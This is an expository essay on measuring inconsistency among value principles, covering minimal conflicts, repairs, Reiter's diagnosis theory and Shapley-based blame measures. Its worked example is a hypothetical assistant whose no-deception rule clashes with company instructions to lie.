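# Measuring inconsistency among value principles and finding which one is at fault

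## What is a minimal conflict among principles?

A value principle is a short statement of what someone ought to do or protect, such as "keep promises", "tell the truth" or "do what the customer asks". Professional codes, moral theories and the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave all contain many of them. People tend to write and judge these principles one at a time, and each can look reasonable. But in some situations nobody could obey all of them, so at least one has to give way, and the question is which one is at fault.

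Logicians and engineers have studied a closely related question since the 1970s. They start with a base, which is a finite list of sentences taken exactly as written, and assume it is inconsistent. Their methods find the smallest groups of sentences that conflict and every way to restore consistency without changing more than necessary. It is much less clear whether this identifies the faulty principle.

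### From principles to sentences

"Keep your promises" is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking it cannot contradict anything. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges*, make this point about norms in general and look instead at what the norms require. Principles conflict in a situation if the things they require, given the facts, could not all come true together with those facts, even though someone could satisfy each principle alone.

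Here is a small case, the honesty example. A company gives its AI assistant four rules:

- **H**: never deceive a user.
- **R1**: tell shoppers that stock is low, whatever the stock.
- **R2**: tell anyone who asks that you are human.
- **R3**: tell patients that a treatment has no side effects.

A shopper has just asked about stock, a curious user has asked whether the assistant is human, and a patient has asked about a treatment's side effects. The warehouse is full, the assistant is a computer program, and the treatment makes some patients sick. The letter p stands for "the assistant tells the shopper that stock is low", q for "the assistant tells the curious user that it is human", and r for "the assistant tells the patient that the treatment has no side effects". R1 requires p, R2 requires q and R3 requires r. In each case the assistant would be saying something false and the listener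 would believe it, so H requires not-p, not-q and not-r.

Whether principles conflict depends on the facts. R1 and H are compatible on a day when stock is low, and R3 requires nothing if no patient writes in. Pigozzi and van der Torre show that this makes it hard to give a general definition of a coherent set of norms, and they leave the definition as an open challenge. If two rules require x and not-x under the same condition, they do not conflict while that condition is false, yet something still seems wrong with them. But requiring norms to be compatible in every conceivable situation seems too strong. The facts used in the test also cannot include a violation, because then Adam's fall would show that God's commands were incoherent. The honesty example avoids the difficulty by fixing one situation and describing it only up to the moment when the assistant replies.

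### Why the word "inconsistent" is not enough

Classical logic treats all inconsistent bases alike because each one implies every sentence, a property logicians call explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits William of Soissons with discovering the argument for explosion in the twelfth century. The version in another encyclopedia article, *Paraconsistent Logics*, also applies to the assistant. R1 gives p, so "p, or the assistant deletes the shopper's account" is true, since an "or" sentence needs only one true half. But H gives not-p, which rules out the first half, so the second must hold, and the assistant deletes the shopper's account. The rules never mention accounts, and the same steps would derive any other sentence.

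Conflicting obligations also cause explosion in standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of "ought". If a person ought to bring about A and also ought to bring about not-A, it follows that they ought to bring about B, for any B. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this deontic explosion and study logics that avoid it. Any logic that blocks explosion is called paraconsistent. One simple kind draws conclusions only from consistent parts of the base, so using it still requires working out which parts are consistent.

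### The smallest groups that clash

A minimal conflict is a group of principles that cannot all hold together, though removing any one of them would let the rest hold. Logicians call it a "minimal inconsistent subset" or, in the literature on automated reasoning, a "minimal unsatisfiable subset". Kabir and Meel (2025), in *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes*, mention its use in requirements analysis, where it identifies a group of a client's requirements that cannot be met together and leaves out any that play no part in that conflict. Hunter and Konieczny (2008), in *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, call these groups "the purest form of inconsistency".

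The assistant's four rules have sixteen subsets, counting the empty one. The seven that combine H with one or more of the R rules are inconsistent. Only {H,R1}, {H,R2} and {H,R3} are minimal. {H,R1,R2} is not minimal because removing R2 leaves it inconsistent. R1, R2 and R3 do not conflict with one another, since an assistant can tell all three lies.

A minimal conflict can involve more than two principles. Suppose a leaflet lists twenty side effects, and three rules require the assistant to keep every reply under a hundred words, to name every listed side effect, and to give a full-sentence explanation of each one it names. The assistant can follow any two of these rules. It can list all twenty names briefly, name and explain only two, or explain all twenty at length. It cannot follow all three, and comparing the rules two at a time would not reveal this.

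At the other extreme, a single self-contradictory sentence is a minimal conflict by itself. Hunter and Konieczny give a base of seven sentences that shows several sizes at once: a; not-a; "not-a and c"; "a or d"; not-d; "b and not-b"; and e. They list four minimal conflicts:

- {"b and not-b"}
- {a, not-a}
- {a, "not-a and c"}
- {not-a, "a or d", not-d}

There is a fifth minimal conflict. In the last group, "not-a and c" can replace not-a, because it implies not-a, and the resulting trio is also minimal. A program is better suited to this search, since two specialists can miss a conflict among only seven sentences. But programs also have limits, because the number of minimal conflicts can be large. No minimal conflict contains another, so by Sperner's theorem there are at most 252 for ten principles and 184,756 for twenty. Kabir and Meel therefore treat listing them all as intractable in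 theory, though their software, which translates the search into a form of logic programming, often works in practice.

### What can stay and what must go

A maximal consistent subset is a consistent subset of the base that would become inconsistent if any other member of the base were added. The honesty example has two, {H} and {R1,R2,R3}. The pair {R1,R2} is consistent but not maximal, because R3 can be added without contradiction.

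A minimal correction set is the group of principles that a maximal consistent subset leaves out. Removing these principles restores consistency, and none can be put back without losing it. For the assistant, the minimal correction sets are {R1,R2,R3} and {H}. {R1,R2,R3} is minimal even though it has more members than {H}, because putting back any of the three would bring back a conflict with H.

A free principle belongs to no minimal conflict. None of the four rules is free. If we add a fifth, L, "reply in the user's language", then L is free. *On the Measure of Conflicts* (Hunter and Konieczny, 2010) gives an equivalent definition, that a free principle belongs to every maximal consistent subset. With L added, there are two such subsets, {H,L} and {R1,R2,R3,L}, and L belongs to both.

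Pigozzi and van der Torre describe an "all-things-considered" notion of obligation, which counts as obligatory only what all the maximal consistent subsets require. Of the five demands on the assistant, it keeps only L's. This is safe, but it drops the ban on deception along with the instructions to deceive. Their less restrictive notion counts as obligatory whatever at least one maximal consistent subset requires, so the assistant ought to tell the shopper that stock is low and also ought not to. Neither notion gives a way to choose between H and its rivals.

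All these sets depend on how the author has divided the principles. Splitting H into three bans, on deceiving people about stock, about being human and about treatments, still leaves three minimal conflicts, but they no longer share a member. The number of minimal correction sets rises from two to eight, one for each way of choosing a member from every pair, even though the content of the rules is unchanged. Hunter and Konieczny defend this sensitivity to form, at least for some uses: a client who submits two requirements has asked for something different from a client who submits one requirement that joins them with "and". For principles, this defence is only as strong as the reasons for dividing them one way rather than another.

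### Hitting every conflict

The link between conflicts and repairs comes from the diagnosis of broken machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, considers a device with a known design whose observed behavior does not match the design. The design and the observation are fixed. What Reiter is willing to give up is the set of assumptions "this component works", one for each component. A conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would explain the observation, with no component accused needlessly. In the honesty example the facts take the place of the design and the observation, and the principles take the place of the assumptions. (Treating some facts or principles as revisable and others as fixed changes the results.)

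A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. It is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. By Reiter's theorem, the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts.

1. Suppose someone removes a group of principles S but leaves some minimal conflict untouched. That conflict is still there in full, so what remains is inconsistent. Every successful repair must therefore remove a member of every minimal conflict.
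2. Suppose instead that S does contain a member of every minimal conflict. Then no minimal conflict survives whole. But any inconsistent finite list contains one: keep discarding members while the list stays inconsistent, and what is left when no more can go is a minimal conflict. So what remains after removing S is consistent.
3. The successful repairs are therefore exactly the hitting sets, and the repairs that remove nothing needlessly are exactly the minimal ones.

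When the minimal conflicts are {H,R1}, {H,R2} and {H,R3}, there are exactly two minimal repairs. One removes only H, which belongs to all three conflicts. The other keeps H, so it must remove R1, R2 and R3.

Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits. It has two exclusive-or gates X1 and X2, two and-gates A1 and A2, and an or-gate O1. With inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should give a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but it gives a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 0. If X1 and X2 both worked, the sum digit would be right, so {X1,X2} is a conflict. If X1, A2 and O1 all worked, the carry would be right, so {X1,A2,O1} is another. The three diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of these conflicts, {X1}, {X2,A2} and {X2,O1}. A1 appears in neither conflict, so it is not in any diagnosis.

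Reiter also turned the theorem into a search procedure that does not need all the conflicts in advance. In the honesty example, a theorem prover first returns some conflict, say {H,R1}. One of the two must be removed, so the search branches. Removing H leaves the rest consistent, so {H} is a repair. If the search removes R1 instead, the prover returns another conflict, say {H,R2}. Removing H as well would only add an unnecessary removal to the repair already found, so the search abandons that branch and removes R2. The prover then returns {H,R3}, and removing R3 completes the other repair, {R1,R2,R3}. The whole search takes five calls to the prover. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that the procedure as Reiter described it, though not the theorem, could miss diagnoses under certain conditions, and they published a corrected version.

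Conversely, the minimal conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets, as *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) explains. A minimal set that hits both {H} and {R1,R2,R3} contains H and exactly one of the R rules, which gives the three original pairs. A complete list of conflicts therefore determines the complete list of repairs, and vice versa.

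Step 1 of the argument assumes that adding sentences never resolves a conflict. This always holds in classical logic, but it can fail when rules have open-ended exceptions. Suppose H ended with "unless another rule declares the conversation a game", and the assistant assumed there was no game until some rule declared one. H and R2 would conflict, but adding a rule that declares every conversation a game would resolve the conflict without removing anything. *Understanding Inconsistency* (Ulbricht, 2019) shows that the duality fails for logics of this kind, and restores it by counting only groups that stay inconsistent no matter what else from the base is added to them. The honesty example has no exception clauses, so the classical version applies.

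### Involvement and defect

Now suppose that H is a sound principle and that R1, R2 and R3 are bad ones. We stipulate this, rather than derive it from the logic, so that we can check each method against a known right answer.

Reiter's preference among diagnoses does not carry over well from circuits to value principles. A single component is a diagnosis exactly when it belongs to every minimal conflict, and Reiter ranks these single-fault diagnoses above the others, which makes X1 the chief suspect in the adder. In the honesty example, only H, the ban on deception, belongs to every minimal conflict, so the same preference would remove it. Reiter's reason for the preference is that components normally fail independently, which makes one failure more likely than several at once. That assumption is reasonable for gates but much less so for three rules that may all come from one author who was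 partly concerned with sales.

Being involved in a conflict is different from being defective. A principle is involved if it belongs to some minimal conflict, which depends on the other principles in the list. It is defective if it ought to be changed or dropped on its merits, however many conflicts it belongs to. Deleting R1, R2 and R3 makes H free without changing its wording or making it a better rule. Deleting H instead leaves a consistent list in which every rule is free, even though they all require the assistant to lie.

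So a defective principle may be involved in no conflicts, even if a sound one is involved in all of them. A conflict also need not contain a defective principle. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention someone who has promised to finish a paper by tonight and has also promised to have dinner with a friend. There may be nothing wrong with either promise, or with the principle of keeping promises, though philosophers disagree about whether such dilemmas are genuine. Methods that divide the blame for a conflict among its members measure how involved each principle is, but we still need a way to relate that measure to the principle's merit.

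Reiter did not expect conflicts alone to show which components are faulty, even in circuits. When several diagnoses remain, "without further information about the system, one cannot conjecture a unique diagnosis". An engineer can get that information by measuring the output of X1, but it is harder to say what the equivalent measurement would be for a principle such as a ban on deception.

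## How does the Shapley value divide blame for a conflict?

An inconsistency measure gives the total blame to be divided. It assigns one number to a whole base, and the number is zero when the base is consistent. Hunter and Konieczny (2006), in *Shapley Inconsistency Values*, proposed dividing that number among the sentences of the base with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a team earns. The result is a blame measure, which gives each principle a number for its part in the inconsistency.

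### Measures of a whole base

*On the Complexity of Inconsistency Measurement* (Thimm and Wallner, 2019) compares seventeen inconsistency measures. Four kinds are enough to show how much the measures can differ.

The drastic measure is 1 for every inconsistent base and 0 for every consistent one. The honesty example scores 1, and so would a list with a hundred unrelated conflicts.

The conflict count is the number of minimal conflicts. The honesty example scores 3.

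Knight's measure, from the early 2000s, is the largest number η such that every member of the base can have a probability of at least η at the same time. In the honesty example, H and R1 cannot both be satisfied, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and η cannot exceed 1/2. Every rule has a probability of 1/2 if the assistant tells no lies with probability 1/2 and all three lies with probability 1/2, so η is 1/2. A consistent base has an η of 1, and a base with a self-contradictory member has an η of 0, so Thimm and Wallner use 1 − η, which rises with inconsistency.

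For a single minimal conflict with n members, η is (n−1)/n. At least one member fails in every situation, so the members' probabilities of failing add up to at least 1, and some member fails with a probability of at least 1/n. Mixing the n situations in which exactly one member fails, in equal parts, achieves this bound. Large conflicts therefore count as mild. Hunter and Konieczny illustrate the idea with a lottery. For each of n tickets, we assume that it will not win, and we also assume that some ticket will. With two tickets this is a blatant contradiction, but with a million it hardly seems like one. (They give η as (n−1)/n here, but the base has n+1 members, so their own formula gives n/(n+1).)

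The last kind of measure is based on variables, the letters such as p that stand for simple statements. It uses a logic with a third truth value, "both true and false", or "both" for short. A sentence is acceptable if it is true or "both". The measure is the smallest share of variables that must be marked "both" to make every member acceptable. R1 needs p to be true or "both", and H needs p to be false or "both", so p must be "both". The same goes for q and r, so the score is 3 out of 3, or 1.

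The table also includes a fifth measure, the smallest number of principles whose removal restores consistency. The columns show the same demands on the assistant, written in three ways.

| Measure | Four rules as written | H split into three bans | All four rules joined into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic measure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict count | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 minus Knight's η | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
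| Share of variables marked "both" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fewest removals | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The share of variables depends only on the combined content of the rules, so it stays the same however the contradiction is spread among them. The conflict count and Knight's measure do depend on that spread, but they give a single self-contradictory sentence the same score whether it contradicts itself about one matter or ten.

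### What a measure should satisfy

Hunter and Konieczny set four conditions in their 2010 paper:

- Consistency: the number is zero exactly when the base is consistent.
- Monotony: adding principles never lowers the number.
- Free formula independence: removing a free principle leaves the number unchanged.
- Dominance: adding a stronger sentence raises the number at least as much as adding a weaker sentence that it implies, unless the stronger one contradicts itself.

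The 2006 version also required the number to lie between 0 and 1. The later paper made this optional, which allows the conflict count. The drastic measure and 1 minus Knight's η both meet all four conditions. Hunter and Konieczny list the conflict count as meeting them too, but it sometimes violates dominance.

The share of variables that must be marked "both" fails free formula independence. One example is a base whose only sentence is "((a and not-b) or (b and a and not-a)) and c and not-c", which contradicts itself because of c. Marking c "both", with a true and b false, makes the sentence acceptable, so the score is 1/3. If b is added as a second sentence, it is free, because the only minimal conflict is the long sentence on its own. Yet b can no longer be simply false, so a second variable has to be "both" and the score rises to 2/3.

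The fault may lie in the condition rather than the measure, because the new sentence makes the old conflict worse even though it creates no new one. Hunter and Konieczny therefore also offer a weaker condition, which requires the score to stay the same only when the added sentence is consistent and shares no variables with the rest. The share of variables meets this condition if the list of variables is fixed. If the list could grow, adding "reply in the user's language" to the honesty example would bring in a fourth variable and lower the score from 1 to 3/4.

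### Why not just remove a principle and see what changes?

Hunter and Konieczny use the base {a, "a and b", not-a} to show a problem with measuring a principle's blame by how far the inconsistency of the whole base drops when that principle is removed. For example, a could be "reply in English", "a and b" could be "reply in English and sign every message", and not-a would be "do not reply in English". The minimal conflicts are {a, not-a} and {"a and b", not-a}.

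Under the drastic measure, removing not-a restores consistency, so not-a gets 1. Removing only a or only "a and b" leaves the other in conflict with not-a, so each gets 0. But either one would share the responsibility with not-a if the other were absent. The problem is worse when no single removal restores consistency. If H is split into three bans, all six rules get 0 even though the list is inconsistent.

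Switching to the conflict count helps somewhat. The drops are now 1 for a, 1 for "a and b" and 2 for not-a. They add up to 4 even though there are only two conflicts, because each conflict counts once for every member. In the honesty example, the drops are 3, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 6 for three conflicts. In the lottery, removing any one assumption ends the only conflict, so each assumption gets 1 however many tickets there are, but Hunter and Konieczny want each assumption's share to shrink as the lottery grows.

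The removal test compares only the full list with the list minus one principle. Shapley's rule also measures the principle's effect in every shorter list, including lists where other conflicts do not mask that effect.

### Shapley's rule

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 for cooperative games. Such a game has a set of players and a function that gives the amount each group of them can earn by working together, with zero for the empty group. Hunter and Konieczny give an example with three players. Alone, players 1 and 3 can earn 1 each, and player 2 can earn nothing. Players 1 and 2 together can earn 10, players 1 and 3 can earn 4, and players 2 and 3 can earn 11. All three together can earn 12, and the rule determines how they should share it.

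Suppose the players join one at a time and each takes whatever they add to the group's earnings. If they join in the order 1, 2, 3, player 1 takes 1, player 2 takes 9 and player 3 takes 2. Player 2 would take nothing by joining first. Since there is no reason to prefer one order, the Shapley value averages what each player takes over all six orders. Player 1 gets 17/6, player 2 gets 35/6 and player 3 gets 20/6, which add up to 12. Player 2 gets the most despite earning nothing alone, because the other two can't earn much without player 2.

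To divide blame, Hunter and Konieczny replace the players with the sentences of a base and the earnings with inconsistency. The blame on a principle α in a base K is

$$S_\alpha(K)=\sum_{C\subseteq K,\ \alpha\in C}\frac{(c-1)!\,(n-c)!}{n!}\,\bigl(I(C)-I(C\setminus\{\alpha\})\bigr)$$

Here I is the chosen inconsistency measure and n is the number of principles in K. The sum runs over every group C that contains α, and c is the size of C. The bracketed term is the inconsistency that α adds to the rest of C. The fraction is the share of all n! orderings of the principles in which the other members of C come before α and everything else comes after it, because there are (c−1)! ways to arrange those before and (n−c)! ways to arrange those after.

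### The honesty example

The assistant has four rules, so there are 24 orders. This table has what we need for H, the ban on deception.

| Size of group | Groups containing H | Weight of each | H adds (drastic measure) | H adds (conflict count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/12 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 3 |

Under the drastic measure, the blame on H is 3/12 + 3/12 + 1/4 = 3/4. This is also the fraction of orders in which H is not first, because the R rules are consistent with one another and H makes the list inconsistent whenever at least one of them comes before it. R1 makes a consistent list inconsistent only if H comes first and R1 second. Otherwise, either there is no conflict yet or another R rule has already caused one. H comes first and R1 second in 2 of the 24 orders, so R1 gets 1/12, as do R2 and R3. The four shares add up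 to 1, the drastic score of the whole list.

Under the conflict count, the blame on H is 3/12 + 6/12 + 3/4 = 3/2. R1 adds one conflict whenever H comes before it, which happens in half of the orders, so R1 gets 1/2. The other two also get 1/2 each, and the four values add up to 3.

The other two measures rescale the drastic score and the conflict count, so they divide blame in the same proportions. For every inconsistent group of these rules, 1 minus Knight's η is 1/2, half the drastic score, so H gets 3/8 and each R rule 1/24. The share of variables is a third of the conflict count here, so H gets 1/2 and each R rule 1/6. H bears three quarters or half of the total blame, depending on the measure, and always more than any other rule. Hunter and Konieczny suggest using these values in negotiation, where the parties would weaken the sentences with the highest blame first. Here they would start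 with H, the ban on deception.

In other cases, changing the measure also changes the ranking. One example is the set of sentences a, b, "b and c", and "not-b and not-c", where a is unrelated to the others. The conflict count assigns 1/2 each to b and "b and c", and 1 to "not-b and not-c". The share of variables assigns these three sentences 1/18, 4/18 and 7/18. It ranks "b and c" above b because "b and c" contradicts "not-b and not-c" on both variables, while b contradicts it on only one.

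### Equal shares in a single conflict

If a base contains exactly one minimal conflict, then under either the drastic measure or the conflict count, each of the conflict's n members has a Shapley value of 1/n, and every other principle has a value of 0.

1. Add the principles one at a time, in any order. The list stays consistent until the last member of the conflict arrives, because until then no minimal conflict is complete.
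2. At that moment the measure goes from 0 to 1, so the last member to arrive takes the whole amount. Nothing that comes before or after adds anything.
3. Over all the orders, each of the n members is the last to arrive equally often. So each takes the whole amount in 1/n of the orders, and its average is 1/n.

Each of the three rules about the side-effects leaflet therefore gets 1/3. In the lottery with n tickets, each assumption gets 1/(n+1), which shrinks as the lottery grows, as Hunter and Konieczny wanted.

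If the base consists only of the conflict, the shares are equal under every other measure too, whatever the merits of the principles. Every smaller group is consistent and scores 0, so the last member to arrive always gets the full score. With 1 minus Knight's η, the full score is 1/n and each member's share is 1/n².

### Adding up over conflicts

With the conflict count, the result for one conflict gives the blame in any base. The number of minimal conflicts in a group is a sum with one term for each minimal conflict M of the base, and the term is 1 if the group contains all of M and 0 if not. Shapley's formula averages differences, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So we can work out the blame for each conflict separately and add the results. A principle gets 1/|M| from each minimal conflict M that contains it, where |M| is the number of members of M, and nothing from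 the rest:

$$S_\alpha(K)=\sum_{M\ni\alpha}\frac{1}{|M|}$$

H belongs to three pairs, so its blame is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2. R1 belongs to one pair, so its blame is 1/2, and we can find both values without going through the 24 orders.

The blame values depend on having a correct list of conflicts. Hunter and Konieczny apply the formula to their base of seven sentences using only the four minimal conflicts they had listed, omitting the fifth. They give "not-a and c" a blame of 1/2, and "a or d" and not-d 1/3 each. Including the fifth conflict raises these values to 5/6, 2/3 and 2/3. Their figures therefore assign more blame to not-a than to "not-a and c", although the correct values for the two are equal.

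No such formula holds for the drastic measure, because a second conflict doesn't raise the measure once the list is inconsistent, so one principle's blame can change a great deal when other principles are added. Suppose the company adds a second honesty rule, "never state a falsehood", which conflicts with the same three R rules. Under the drastic measure, H's blame falls from 3/4 to 3/10, the new rule also gets 3/10, and each R rule's blame rises from 1/12 to 2/15. Under the conflict count, H's blame stays at 3/2 because H still belongs to three pairs, but each R rule's blame doubles from 1/2 to 1.

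### Five assumptions about blame

Hunter and Konieczny prove that the blame measure based on the conflict count is the only one that satisfies five axioms, each an assumption about what blame is.

- Distribution: the blame on all the principles adds up to the inconsistency of the base. This treats inconsistency as a fixed amount that the principles must bear in full. None of it can fall on the facts, though the honesty example would contain one conflict fewer if the warehouse were empty.
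- Symmetry: two principles that would add the same amount of inconsistency to every group containing neither of them get the same blame. Blame can therefore depend only on how a principle conflicts with others, and not on what it requires, who wrote it or how well supported it is.
- Minimality: a free principle gets no blame. However bad a rule is, it is blameless until it conflicts with something.
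- Decomposability: if we can divide a base into parts, which may overlap, so that each minimal conflict falls in exactly one part, then a principle's blame in the base is the sum of its blame in the parts. This assumes that conflicts do not interact. A principle's tenth conflict counts neither more nor less than its first.
- MinInc (short for "minimal inconsistent"): every minimal conflict contains the same amount of inconsistency, namely 1. A conflict over whether to warn a patient about side effects weighs as much as one over whether to tell a shopper that stock is low.

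The proof treats each minimal conflict separately, which decomposability allows. Minimality gives a share of zero to any principle outside the conflict. No principle in the conflict causes an inconsistency until all the others are present, so they are interchangeable, and symmetry gives them equal shares. Distribution and MinInc make those shares add up to 1, so each principle in a conflict M gets 1/|M|.

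Decomposability is mathematically the most debatable of the five axioms. It replaces Shapley's additivity axiom, which states that when two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that a combined game has its own structure, and people may not play it as if it were two separate games. Hunter and Konieczny quote this objection and reply that logical bases interact through the new conflicts that appear when they are joined. They therefore apply the axiom only when joining two bases creates no new conflicts.

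Their 2008 version allowed a base to be divided into only two parts at a time, which is too weak for the proof. For example, a base might contain three rules: reply only in English, reply only in French, and reply only in German. Each pair of rules is a minimal conflict. But any two of these pairs together contain all three rules, and therefore the third conflict too, so we cannot build up the base one conflict at a time. The 2010 version allows any number of parts at once.

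This uniqueness result is also limited in scope, because it singles out one way of dividing the conflict count, and the conflict count itself comes from MinInc. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) makes the same point about dividing responsibility for a database query's answer among the facts in the database. Shapley's axioms leave only one way to share the value of a given game, but someone has to choose the game, and the reasonable-looking properties that researchers have proposed for responsibility do not settle that choice. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) matches two of the possible games with the measures used here. One game has value 1 if the facts yield the answer and 0 if they do not, like the drastic measure. The other counts the minimal sets of facts that yield the answer, like the conflict count.

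### How much computation it takes

Listing the minimal conflicts is the hard part. Once we have the list, we can easily calculate each principle's share of the blame by adding 1/|M| for every minimal conflict M that contains it.

To find one minimal conflict, we can go through the principles in turn and discard each one whose removal leaves the rest inconsistent. This is manageable because it takes only one consistency check per principle, and although a check can be slow in the worst case, modern solvers are often fast. Confirming that a proposed group is a minimal conflict requires showing that no situation satisfies the whole group and finding, for each member, a situation that satisfies all the others. Problems that combine these two kinds of task form a class called DP, and confirming a minimal conflict is one of the hardest problems in that class. Deciding whether a given principle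 belongs to any minimal conflict seems to be harder still, because it also requires a search through possible groups.

The number of minimal conflicts can also grow exponentially with the length of the base. Suppose an author writes each of twenty instructions in two slightly different versions and adds a rule against carrying out all twenty. Any set containing one version of each instruction and the final rule is a minimal conflict. There are 2^20 ways to choose the versions, so this list of 41 rules has 1,048,576 minimal conflicts. Thimm and Wallner prove that, under standard assumptions, counting minimal conflicts is harder than counting the ways to make a logical formula true, which is already a very hard problem. Kabir and Meel describe two programs that count minimal conflicts without listing them, one approximately and one exactly, but the count gives only the total blame and not each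 rule's share.

Computing the drastic measure's Shapley value directly means going through every group of principles, and thirty principles form more than a billion groups. Sampling is a good alternative. Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues (2024), in *The Shapley Value in Database Management*, describe a method that draws random orders, records what the member in question adds in each, and takes the average. By a standard bound, about 740 random orders are enough to estimate a principle's drastic blame to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however long the list is. Each order needs at most two consistency checks.

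Databases are an easier case that researchers understand in more detail. *The Shapley Value of Inconsistency Measures for Functional Dependencies* (Livshits and Kimelfeld, 2022) divides blame among the rows of a table. Rows conflict when together they break a functional dependency, which is a rule that some columns determine others. For example, a train's number and departure time should determine the station it leaves from. In the paper's timetable, nine rows describe train 16 at 10:30. Two have it leaving from New York, three from Philadelphia, three from Boston and one from Washington, so 29 pairs of rows conflict over the station.

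Each conflict of this kind involves exactly two rows, so a row's blame under the conflict count is half the number of rows it conflicts with. A computer can find this quickly for any set of dependencies. The Washington row gets 4, the New York rows get 7/2 each, and the others get 3 each. (The first New York row gets more than the first Philadelphia row, not less, as Livshits and Kimelfeld write.) The row that agrees with no other gets the most blame, regardless of where the train really leaves from.

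The Shapley value of the drastic measure is harder to compute, even here. Livshits and Kimelfeld prove that it can be computed quickly if and only if the dependencies are equivalent to a set whose left-hand sides form a chain, each containing the one before. "Train and time determine the station" and "train, time and duration determine the destination" form such a chain. If we replace the second with "train and station determine the time", there is no chain, and the problem becomes as hard as counting all the ways to pair off the members of two groups when only some pairings are allowed and some members may stay single. Sampling still works well in these cases because, with n rows, any row with some blame gets at least 1/(n(n−1)), which is never too small to estimate. When n is 4, that minimum is 1/12, which is what each R rule gets.

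For value principles, the fast method for the conflict count works only if every conflict is between two principles. A program can check all 4,950 pairs among a hundred principles, but checking pairs would miss the three-way conflict among the leaflet rules.

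## Do other blame measures give the same answer?

The Shapley value of the conflict count is one way to score how much each principle is to blame. Raddaoui, Straßer and Jabbour (2024), in *Towards a Principle-based Framework for Assessing the Contribution of Formulas*, compare nine blame measures and note that none of the older ones has become standard.

### Three rivals

The simplest alternative measure counts the minimal conflicts a principle belongs to, without dividing by their size. H, the ban on deception, belongs to three minimal conflicts, and each R rule belongs to one.

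Another rival measure scores a principle by counting the principles, including itself, that are no longer in conflict once it is removed. Removing H ends the conflict for all four principles, so H scores 4. Removing R1 leaves H in conflict with R2 and R3, so R1 scores 1.

Kedian Mu proposed a third blame measure in 2015, based on repairs. A principle's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal correction set that contains it, or 0 if no minimal correction set contains it. {H} is a minimal correction set, so H scores 1. The only minimal correction set containing R1 is {R1,R2,R3}, so R1 scores 1/3.

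| Measure | H | R1, R2 and R3, each |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of the conflict count | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Number of conflicts | 3 | 1 |
| Mu's responsibility | 1 | 1/3 |
| Principles freed by its removal | 4 | 1 |

All four measures rank H worst, although we stipulated that H is the sound rule. Their agreement is weak evidence against H, because all four scores come from the same three minimal conflicts.

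### Responsibility and making a difference

Mu's measure follows the account of causal responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). If a candidate wins an election 6–5, switching any one winning vote would change the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, switching a single vote would not change the result, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped cause the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count the fewest other changes needed before switching a given vote would change the result. If that number is N, the vote's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1). At 6–5, no other changes are needed, so each winning vote has a responsibility of 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides first, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6.

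For a list of principles, the outcome is inconsistency and the changes are removals of other principles. Removing H alone restores consistency, but removing R1 does so only after R2 and R3 have been removed. Those are two changes, so R1's responsibility is 1/3.

This always gives the same number as Mu's definition. Let k be the smallest number of other principles we must remove before α makes the difference, and choose k principles that achieve this. Removing them together with α restores consistency, but removing them alone does not, so some minimal correction set contains α and has at most k+1 members. Conversely, if a minimal correction set has m members including α, removing the other m−1 leaves a list in which α makes the difference, so m is at least k+1. The smallest minimal correction set containing α therefore has exactly k+1 members.

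Chockler and Halpern use the word "blame" differently, to mean the responsibility someone should expect to bear given what they know. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. We can average scores over uncertain facts about the assistant in the same way. Say a reviewer thinks the warehouse is equally likely to be full or nearly empty. If it is nearly empty, R1 conflicts with nothing and scores 0, while R2 and R3 score 1/2 each. The averages are 1/6 for R1, 5/12 each for R2 and R3, and still 1 for H.

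Chockler and Halpern don't intend either notion to settle moral questions. They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which they think a moral judgment needs. They say that Truman was certainly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision also requires comparing it with his alternatives. Likewise, H's score of 1 does not show that deleting H would improve the assistant.

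### A list that splits the measures

Raddaoui and colleagues give a base on which the measures disagree: p, not-p, q, "not-q or r", and not-r. It has two minimal conflicts, a pair and a trio, that share no members. We get the same pattern if we add "reply in English" and "do not reply in English" to the three rules about the side-effects leaflet. The assistant can follow any two of those three rules but not all three.

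| Measure | Each language rule | Each leaflet rule | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of the conflict count | 1/2 | 1/3 | Language rules |
| Number of conflicts | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Mu's responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | Neither |
| Principles freed by its removal | 2 | 3 | Leaflet rules |

The Shapley share is lower for the leaflet rules because the blame for their conflict is split among three rules. The last measure is higher for them because removing one leaflet rule frees two others, while removing a language rule frees only one. Mu's measure gives a tie because every minimal correction set has two members, one from each conflict.

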